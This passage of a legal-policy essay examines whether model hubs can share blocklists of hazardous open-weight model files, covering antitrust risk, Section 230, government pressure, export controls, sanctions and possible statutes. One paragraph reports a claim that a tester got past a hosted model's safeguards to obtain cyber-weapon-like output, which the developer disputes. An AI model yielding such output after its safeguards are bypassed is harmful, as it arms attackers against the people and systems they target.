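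This makes an advisory list much safer than a binding one. GIFCT's members, for instance, decide for themselves what to do after a match. Hubs could share evidence in the same way, with no duty to block a file and no penalty for keeping it. Courts can still infer an agreement from how companies behave, so each hub should record its own reasons for each decision.

Congress drew this distinction for computer security in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from competition law when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but not when they took part in boycotts. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily the next month. Even while the Act is in force, the exemption may not cover sharing a hash of a model that could write cyberattacks but hasn't been used in one, and it doesn't cover information about biological weapons.

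A company that releases open weights to attract paying customers could sue more easily than a hobbyist who gives a model away. The company could point to lost business, particularly if most of those customers found it through Hugging Face, while the hobbyist may have no lost sales to claim for.

American officials have recently taken an unusual interest in joint decisions about content. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies, claiming they had organised a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. The alliance had published common standards for the kinds of content advertisers might avoid. The federation closed the alliance within days and said the allegations had drained its resources.

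In June 2025, the Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that they not join with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers could still decide where to spend their money. The following month, the Justice Department filed a statement in a lawsuit that accused news organisations of working with platforms to suppress rival publishers. The department argued that competition law protects competition between viewpoints as well as competition on price.

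A list of models that a published test shows can help with biological weapons has little to do with political views. It would be easier to attack if it also included models tuned to be "uncensored", or if most entries came from one country and the test results didn't account for that. The advertisers' experience shows that a voluntary organisation can close before any court decides whether it broke the law.

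### Why Nvidia's ownership matters

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train and run large models, and it publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Many models on Hugging Face compete with Nemotron, and some developers design their models to run well on other companies' chips.

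This gives a blocked developer an argument like Enigma's. Suppose Hugging Face's staff found that an Nvidia rival's model was good at cyberattacks and listed it, but left a similar Nemotron model off the list. Even if their tests fully justified the difference, the developer could allege that Nvidia wanted to weaken a competitor. Under the 2019 ruling, that allegation might be enough to get past an early Section 230 defence. As an independent company, Hugging Face had less to gain from favouring one developer's models.

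The purchase also affects how a court would assess a boycott. Losing access to Hugging Face would hurt a developer more than losing access to several small hubs. The owners of other hubs have conflicts of interest too. Microsoft owns GitHub, Google owns Kaggle, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, runs ModelScope. An agreement among the largest hubs would therefore involve companies that compete to develop AI.

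Hubs could reduce this problem by having an outside laboratory test the models. The laboratory could work, as far as possible, without knowing who made each model, and apply the same threshold to the hub owners' own models. Hubs could pay it fixed fees regardless of the results. These steps wouldn't prevent a lawsuit, but they would make an anticompetitive motive much harder to prove.

### When officials help write the list

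Governments know things about biological weapons and cyberattacks that hubs don't, so hubs might welcome their advice. An official may tell a hub that a model looks dangerous and try to persuade it to act, but may not threaten punishment to suppress speech that the government couldn't ban directly. This rule protects model weights only if courts treat them as speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered an official blacklist. Rhode Island had created a commission to encourage morality in young people. The commission wrote to book and magazine distributors, naming titles it found objectionable for readers under 18. It thanked the distributors in advance for cooperating, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent its lists to the police. One distributor received at least 35 notices, and a police officer usually visited to ask what he had done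 about them. The distributor stopped selling the titles and returned unsold copies.

The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, and no court had found the listed books obscene. Rhode Island argued that it was merely giving advice. The Court held that the system was censorship in practice, because distributors don't lightly ignore an official who threatens them with prosecution. It also objected that publishers received no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books, and that no judge supervised the list.

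A government list of model hashes could easily follow the same pattern. If an agency sent the list to hubs with a reminder of its power to investigate them, a hub would have good reason to delete every listed file, and the developers might never learn that the agency was involved.

The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, wanted them to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association after a school shooting. The NRA alleged that she had offered to overlook some other violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if its executives helped. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A lower court later dismissed the claim against Vullo personally because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

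Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A scientist at a research agency could safely publish the results of a model test. A call from the department that issues a hub's export licences would be legally riskier, even if the caller were polite.

A developer would also have to prove that the government caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court dismissed a case over federal officials' contacts with social media companies because the platforms had often made similar decisions on their own. A listing body could help everyone by recording who proposed each entry and testing government proposals like any others. A complete ban on government entries, like GIFCT's, would exclude some of the people best able to judge the evidence on biological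 hazards.

### How far contract can carry a list

Hubs can write terms that let them use a shared list as evidence. Each hub could reserve the right to refuse models with dangerous capabilities, as measured by a published test, and an independent body could send its test results to all the hubs. Each hub would then decide under its own terms whether to refuse a model. This arrangement would probably have let Hugging Face identify many of the copied Civitai models as they were uploaded, if it had adopted a rule against them.

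A binding blocklist is much harder to support this way. A promise to refuse every listed file strengthens a developer's claim that the hubs have organised a boycott, but without that promise, one hub may keep a popular model that the others remove. Contracts also can't force a hub to join if it profits from staying out, and each hub can change its terms or leave whenever it wants.

The terms protect the hub more than the listing body. Hugging Face's cap on damages extends to its contractors, so a body that worked for the company might benefit from it. But if someone else uploaded a developer's model, the developer may never have accepted those terms. The body could buy insurance and raise money for legal costs. GitHub set up a $1 million defence fund in 2020, after copyright complaints against software developers, but the fund defended people who had published code rather than those who removed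 it.

All of this assumes that Section 230 survives. In 2024, the leaders of the House committee responsible for the law proposed letting it expire at the end of 2025, but Congress did not pass their draft. A later bipartisan Senate bill from Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin would repeal it after two years. Without Section 230, hubs could still rely on their terms. They could also claim a First Amendment right to choose what they carry, based on the Supreme Court's remarks about social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), although hosting downloadable files may involve less editorial judgment than curating a feed.

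Repeal would also expose hubs to more lawsuits over the models they leave up. Before 1996, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. If courts took that approach to weights, a victim of a cyberattack could argue that a hub had checked a model against the list, seen the warning and hosted the model anyway. A hub might then remove every listed model, including those it would have kept after looking at the evidence, or stop checking the list so that nobody could say it had been warned.

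## Could export controls supply the missing legal basis?

American export controls couldn't supply the legal basis under the current rules, because they exclude most information that anyone can download. In November 2026 the government also removed the only control that named model weights. It could still change the rules, as it has for files for 3D-printing guns. That would give American hubs a strong legal reason to stop offering certain models to the whole world, but an American who kept one of those models at home would not be committing a crime.

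### How a licence requirement works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

An exporter first checks whether an item is subject to the EAR. These regulations normally cover anything in the United States, wherever it came from, as well as American items abroad and some foreign items that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

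The exporter then looks for the item on the control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 5D002 covers encryption software. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software, and the last three digits for the particular entry. Each entry describes the item's technical features and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether a shipment needs a licence. An item that fits no entry usually needs no licence, but BIS can still require one for a particular customer or use.

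Sending an item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out most of these definitions in 2016 in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

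In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks weights fit these rules best because they are the technology itself. If BIS controlled a model's weights, an engineer in California who gave a copy to a French colleague at the next desk would probably be exporting them to France. Giving them to an American colleague, or keeping them on her own computer for years, would not be an export.

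A person who wilfully exports an item without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison, twice the usual maximum for a first offence of possessing child sexual abuse images. But the crime is the transfer, and whether a transfer is lawful depends on who receives the item and where. Neither can be determined from a hash, which identifies only the file.

### Why posted weights fall outside the rules

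Most weights on hubs need no export licence because the EAR exclude published technology and software. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A model that anyone can download from Hugging Face and pass on therefore falls outside the EAR, however dangerous it is.

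Publishing a model would normally take it outside the EAR, even if the model resembles something on the control list. ECCN 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed to generate or deliver programs that break into computers, and a model tuned to write such programs might fit that description.

Under this wording, a file may not count as published if its publisher approves each user or forbids users to share copies. A hub that responded to a warning by replacing open downloads with approvals could therefore bring a model back under the EAR, at least if nobody had posted it elsewhere. This would matter little for most models, since they fit no entry on the list, but BIS could then demand a licence.

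The government has one other route, because the 2018 Act covers some high-risk activities of Americans as well as exports of items, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS uses this power mainly against people who knowingly support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. A hub that offers a file to everyone would rarely know that it was helping such a programme, so ordering it to delete a public model on this ground would extend the power far beyond its usual use.

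### The short life of ECCN 4E091

For a time, the control list included some weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A related rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad using American chips.

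The control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would cover less as open models improved. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that this left most open-source AI development uncontrolled. The objection is fair if the aim was to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone. But the government was trying to protect models that foreign competitors did not yet have, and a licence can't protect a model they have already downloaded.

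The threshold would have been a poor basis for a blocklist in any case, because it measured the computing power used in training, not what the model could do. Someone can tune a small model for hacking with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

Companies never had to comply. In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule.

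An announcement can't repeal a regulation, however, so the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine what the department had done, and GAO concluded in 2026 that the announcement was not a final action. But GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

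BIS formally repealed the control in a rule about renting computing power from foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this rule removed the 4E091 control on weights and the related rule on weights produced abroad. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so it could still revise the rule. For now, no ECCN specifically names model weights.

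### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the government showed that it could restrict a model without using the list. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

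Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download.

Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. BIS has often sent such letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said the method was not new but called the order's breadth unprecedented. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, whereas earlier ones had typically named particular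 customers.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He also said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

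The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The approved organisations were major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

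Accounts differ on what happened to Mythos after that. In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described the controls on both models as temporary. At about the same time, the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* said Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for limiting access.

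### Was using the model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two provisions as its basis. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS demand a licence when an item might serve foreign military intelligence. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits well. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to people from every country and did not explain how those countries' intelligence services would use the models. Section 4817 requires an interagency process for identifying the technologies it covers. Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place before the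 letter. He said none was necessary, which a challenger could dispute.

A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers Anthropic uses. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology, and neither does the possibility of access. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Even giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form doesn't count as a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

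The government's best reply is that competitors can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, access to the model reveals something about the technology. But a customer who asks one question learns far less about it than someone who receives the weights.

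Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers are controlled technology, because they might contain information necessary to develop an item on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking those answers. But to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

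Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not a release. Fable was back online eight days later, which may have left the court with less to decide. In November, BIS extended its controls to remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access. The House passed a bill in January, but it has not become law, so BIS's authority remains uncertain.

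A hub can't make this argument, because its users download the weights themselves, and a foreign download is plainly a transfer of technology. The hub is protected instead by the fact that the weights are already public. The end-use rule that Lutnick cited applies only to items subject to the EAR, and an openly published model isn't subject to them.

Even without that obstacle, his method would work poorly for a shared list. Nothing about the case appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have to write to each hub separately, and the developer might never learn why the hubs had removed its model. Members of the House wrote in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that the order raised important questions for the wider AI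 industry. Rozenshtein called on Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

### Two kinds of public file that BIS still controls

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, for encryption software and for files used to make guns. Both show that BIS can control something already on the internet.

The US government once treated strong encryption as a weapon. It moved most civilian encryption to the EAR in 1996, after years of argument with software developers, some of whom claimed in court that code was speech. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), putting encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach may count as exporting it, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. Few open-source developers have to worry about this now, because published source code is not subject to the EAR if it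 meets some further conditions. Since 2021, most developers have not had to notify anyone, but those who publish non-standard encryption they invented must email the web address to BIS and the National Security Agency.

A similar rule for weights could require developers of very capable open models only to send the government a link and a hash when they publish a model. Officials would know what was available and could warn hubs about it, but the rule would give nobody a reason to take the model down.

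The gun exception is much stricter. It covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, when someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A written description of the same gun can still count as published. The exception is the closest existing model for a rule on weights because it applies to files that a machine can use directly.

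Its history is less encouraging. In 2013 the State Department, which then controlled exports of such files, told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. After a lawsuit, the department agreed in 2018 to let the group publish, but several states sued to block publication. In January 2020, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule moved many civilian firearms from the State Department's controls to the EAR and added the exception for printing files. A court order kept the files under the State Department until an appeals court lifted it in 2021, as BIS announced in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

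The exception also doesn't affect purely domestic sharing. Defense Distributed later offered its archive to customers after checking that they were in the United States. Copies of the files are still easy to find on other sites.

### Could BIS add model weights?

BIS could probably add a third exception without a new statute, because the exclusion for published material is a BIS regulation. It would have to write a new ECCN describing the weights, require a licence to export them, and add a sentence to section 734.7 keeping them under the EAR after publication. It can also act quickly, as it did with the November rule, which took effect the day it was published and took comments afterwards.

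The main difficulty would be defining which weights the controls cover. A gun-printing file can be identified by the object it produces, but hazardous and harmless models use the same file formats. BIS could set a compute threshold, which would miss small specialised models, or list individual files by their hashes, which people could evade by making trivial changes to the files. A threshold based on capability tests would be more accurate, but it would require someone to run them.

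Under the EAR, exporters normally classify their own items. A small hub would have to decide whether each of its models exceeded the threshold, and it could face severe penalties for a mistake. It could instead ask BIS for an official classification. If BIS published those decisions with the files' hashes, hubs would have something close to a shared blocklist that had legal force and was run by a federal agency.

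A licence rule would formally restrict only exports, but hubs would probably remove the files altogether. A public download page serves the whole world, and Hugging Face does not ask most visitors their nationality. Even Anthropic, which has accounts for its customers, found it easier to shut down two models than to distinguish Americans from foreigners. A licence rule could therefore give American hubs nearly as strong a reason to remove a file as a criminal ban would.

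A hub could instead check its users and serve only Americans, as Defense Distributed did, but an American criminal could then download the model legally. A hub outside the United States would in theory need a licence to pass on American weights, but BIS would struggle to enforce that against a site with no American staff or property. Such a rule can also be unstable, as the 4E091 episode shows.

### Limited review by the courts

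People affected by a federal agency's rule can usually ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or badly reasoned. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review. The appeals court relied on this exemption in the gun-file case when it held that Congress had barred the states' challenge to the new rule.

A developer whose model BIS had classified as hazardous therefore couldn't ask a judge whether the tests were sound. It could appeal within the Commerce Department. It could also argue in court that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win, and a simple scientific mistake might not be grounds for one.

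A hub could therefore remove a file based on its classification, with little risk that a judge would later overturn that classification. But developers would have much less protection against errors than people have under the law on abuse images, where courts enforce the definition.

### Why sanctions law exempts information

The government could also consider economic sanctions, under which the Treasury can forbid Americans to deal with a foreign person or company. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress added the Berman Amendment to that law in 1988, after customs officers had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. The amendment bars the president from using the law's powers to regulate the import or export of information or informational materials, even indirectly. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and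 news feeds.

The exemption for informational materials is meant to protect Americans' access to foreign ideas, including those of hostile governments. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on it to block the first Trump administration's attempt to shut down TikTok, because the app's users exchanged films, photographs and other such materials.

Whether weights qualify for the exemption is unsettled. They are information in a digital file, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers arguably count as informational materials. Legion claims in its lawsuit that they do. The government could respond that people use weights to operate a machine rather than read them as they would a magazine. The exemption also excludes some export-controlled items, so a new ECCN for hazardous weights might weaken a developer's claim.

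The published exclusion serves a similar purpose but is easier to change. Congress wrote the exemption for informational materials into a statute, so the Treasury can't abolish it. The published exclusion is BIS's own rule, and BIS has already narrowed it for guns.

### A Chinese model on an American hub

Suppose a Chinese laboratory uploads a capable coding model to Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone copy it, and also posts it on the Chinese hub ModelScope. An American company tests the model and finds that it is good at breaking into computers.

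The copy on Hugging Face's American servers would ordinarily be subject to the EAR, even though it came from China, because it is in the United States. But the laboratory has published it, so the exclusion applies and Hugging Face can send it to users in France or Brazil without a licence.

The government might then add the laboratory to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans can't supply with controlled items without a licence. This would restrict what Hugging Face could send to the laboratory, but not what it could receive and offer to others. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and its GLM models have stayed on Hugging Face. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has considered listing Moonshot, another Chinese developer, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would affect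 hubs much more directly, though the exemption for informational materials could apply if the order relied on emergency powers.

Treasury sanctions might instead require Hugging Face to close the laboratory's account and stop taking its money. Hugging Face could still argue that a model already open to everyone is informational material. Other users could also upload copies under the same licence.

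Suppose BIS creates an ECCN for models like this one and removes them from the published exclusion. Hugging Face would need a licence for every foreign download and would probably delete the file. Users in France could get it from ModelScope, because BIS generally has no authority over Chinese weights on a Chinese server. Americans could also legally download the model from ModelScope, because the EAR do not control imports.

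This would make the model harder to find and might delay some unskilled users. It would also affect much ordinary development if BIS drew the category too broadly. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review.

The Chinese government might do more to limit future releases. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, some of which concern AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register certain transfers of these technologies, such as licensing them abroad, while regulators consider comments on the draft. It isn't clear how this applies to a company that releases its weights publicly. Even a complete ban on new releases wouldn't remove the copies already on American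 hubs.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Another article in Just Security identifies advanced chipmaking equipment as one place where export controls still impose real burdens, but expresses doubt that they can hold back models that developers worldwide are already adapting. A public model hub is a weak chokepoint by comparison, since a user blocked by one hub can go to another.

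Controls have a better chance before anyone publishes the weights. An American developer may upload a model to a private page on Hugging Face a few days before its release. The published exclusion doesn't apply yet, so BIS could try to require a licence before the developer shares the weights with foreigners. But if weights are speech, the government would be deciding what speech a developer may publish. Vagle (2026) thinks it is still an open question whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

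## Could a new statute ban or delist hazardous weights?

A legislature could supply the legal basis that hubs' terms and export rules don't. It could criminalize possessing certain weights, or only distributing them. It could let an agency name files that every hub must remove, or require hubs to act when they receive a notice. In the United States, any of these laws would face a free-speech challenge, and the outcome is hard to predict because courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech. In late November 2026, none of the main bills in Congress clearly applied to hubs or to weights that a developer had already published.

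### A crime to possess the weights

Making it an offence to possess hazardous weights would bring their legal status closest to that of CSAM. A hub that found a file matching the blocklist would be holding it illegally, so it would have to remove the file whatever its terms allowed, and the developer would have little basis to sue. Britain will treat image generators made to produce CSAM this way once its new offence takes effect.

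Drug law shows how a legislature could tie such an offence to a list. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the US attorney general can add a new drug to the strictest schedule for two years, and extend that by a year, to avoid "an imminent hazard to public safety". Making, selling or possessing the drug then becomes a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple prosecuted for making a designer drug argued that Congress had given the attorney general too much power to define crimes. The Supreme Court disagreed, so Congress could probably let an agency decide which model files are contraband, if it gave the agency clear enough criteria.

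Chemists evade drug lists by altering a molecule slightly and selling it as something new, much as users evade hash lists. In response, Congress extended the law in 1986 to drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones in structure and effect, if they are intended for human consumption. A weights statute could cover derivatives with a similar clause. But chemists often disagree in court about which molecules are similar enough, and experts would probably find it at least as hard to compare two models.

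A ban would most burden people who already have the file. Many thousands may have lawfully downloaded a popular model, and they would become criminals unless they deleted it in time. When the Justice Department decided in 2018 that bump stocks, which let a rifle fire faster, were illegal machine guns, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court later ruled that the department had misread the law, but many owners had already complied. Deleting a file is easier than handing in a gun part, but many people who have the file would never hear of the ban.

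Prosecutors would also have to prove that the holder knew what the model could do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that he knew his rifle could fire automatically. Similarly, someone who uses a coding model to build websites may not know that it can also hack them.

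### A crime to distribute them

A distribution offence would not apply to those users. A security researcher could keep and test a listed model, while a hub that kept offering it to the public could be prosecuted. Section 230 would not protect the hub from federal prosecution, but it would hinder prosecution under a state offence because it overrides conflicting state laws.

The hash list would matter mainly as evidence of what the hub knew. Los Angeles once made booksellers criminally liable for any obscene book in their shops, even if they didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Smith v. California* (1959), because booksellers would have stocked only the books they had inspected. A hub with two million models can't inspect them all either. If courts treated weights like books, Congress would have to limit the offence to hubs that know what they are distributing.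 A listing body could give hubs that knowledge by sending them a model's hash and test results.

Congress would find it harder to decide what intent the law should require of the uploader. If the law covered only models built for crime, it would miss the strongest general models. If it covered any model with a dangerous capability, a company that wanted to publish a coding model would have to predict whether the law applied to it, and a wrong guess could put its staff in prison. Some companies would stop publishing. Congress could let them ask for a ruling before they publish, but that would turn the offence into a licensing system, which raises its own constitutional problems.

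Since 2018, New Jersey has made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. A weights statute could similarly let developers share a listed model only with approved recipients, such as laboratories and security companies. This would preserve some defensive work, although volunteers who maintain free software might not qualify.

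### An agency order that every hub must obey

Congress could also let an agency send hubs a list of hashes and order them to remove the matching files by a deadline. This would be much like a blocklist hubs might build themselves, except that a hub couldn't refuse to join. Hubs would have a good defence against a claim that they had organised a boycott, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

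The European Union already uses such orders for terrorist content. Under a regulation that has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a hosting company anywhere in the Union to remove an item within one hour. The company must normally tell the person who posted the item and keep a copy for six months in case of an appeal. It faces a fine if it ignores the order. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research. Officials can usually judge a video's purpose from the page around it, but a page of model weights may contain only a file name.

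The nearest American example is the 2024 law on TikTok. Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain the app while a Chinese company controlled it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. It also let the president designate other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the government's concern that China could collect data on Americans. Apple and Google removed TikTok, then restored it the next month after the Trump administration assured them it would not enforce the law.

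Companies obey laws like the one restricting TikTok, at least while they expect the government to enforce them. But Congress restricted TikTok because of who owned it. A court might be more sceptical of a law restricting model weights if the government's reason was what people could learn from the model.

Official orders to block illegal material can also block lawful material. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state's attorney general require internet providers to block CSAM. A judge could approve an order after hearing only the attorney general's side, but officials mostly sent informal notices without going to a judge. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court found that providers trying to block about 400 websites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones, because unrelated sites shared an address. The court struck down the law, partly because website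 owners had no chance to object before their sites were blocked.

Identifying models by hash would avoid overblocking, but it would not give the developer a hearing, and a slightly altered copy would still get through. If the agency ordered hubs to remove a model "and its derivatives", each hub would have to work out which files those were, and would probably remove anything that looked related.

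### Removal on notice

Under a notice system, anyone with evidence could tell a hub that a file was hazardous, and the hub would have to assess the claim or lose its legal protection. The government wouldn't have to keep a list. American copyright law and the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, both work roughly like this.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets national regulators recognise expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", a role that would suit a listing body. Platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority, but they still decide what to do. A platform that removes something must give the uploader reasons, and larger platforms must offer a way to appeal. The Act covers illegal content, however, so a legislature would still have to say which weights are illegal to distribute.

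Takedown notices work best when the sender has a special claim over the material, as a copyright owner or the person in an intimate picture does. Because nobody has such a claim over a model that can design cyberattacks, a statute could instead require the sender to give the file's hash, describe the test and report the result, so that the hub or the developer could repeat the test.

The system would also attract bad notices. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined copyright notices sent to Google's search engine and reported in 2016 that roughly three in ten were of questionable validity. Competitors could send misleading notices about each other's models, and a hub that risked a penalty only for leaving a model up would have a strong incentive to remove it. A counter-notice like the one in copyright law would give the developer a remedy, but a wait of about two weeks could ruin an innocent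 developer's launch. But if the original notice was right, a dangerous model could go back online because the sender couldn't afford to sue.

### Are model weights speech?

Congress's freedom to act would depend largely on whether weights are speech and, if so, how the law restricts them. If weights aren't speech, a court would ask only whether the law had a rational purpose. If the law restricts what a program does and burdens speech incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must then serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and can't restrict much more speech than that aim requires. If the law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail. It requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law.

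In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights fall outside the First Amendment in nearly all cases because people don't use them to communicate. A programmer can read a small model's source code and see how it works, but even an expert can't interpret its weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or using complicated tools. Weights serve mainly as instructions for a computer to turn an input into an output.

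The opposing view draws on a set of cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or his paper about it. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations, and it rejected the government's argument that the code lost protection because it was also functional. But the court said it was not ruling on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, which therefore binds no court. The government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide the case again.

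*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It then sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption were valid.

The government's side won in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that computer code can be speech but still upheld an order to take the program down. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it expressed. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, where *Corley* binds the federal courts.

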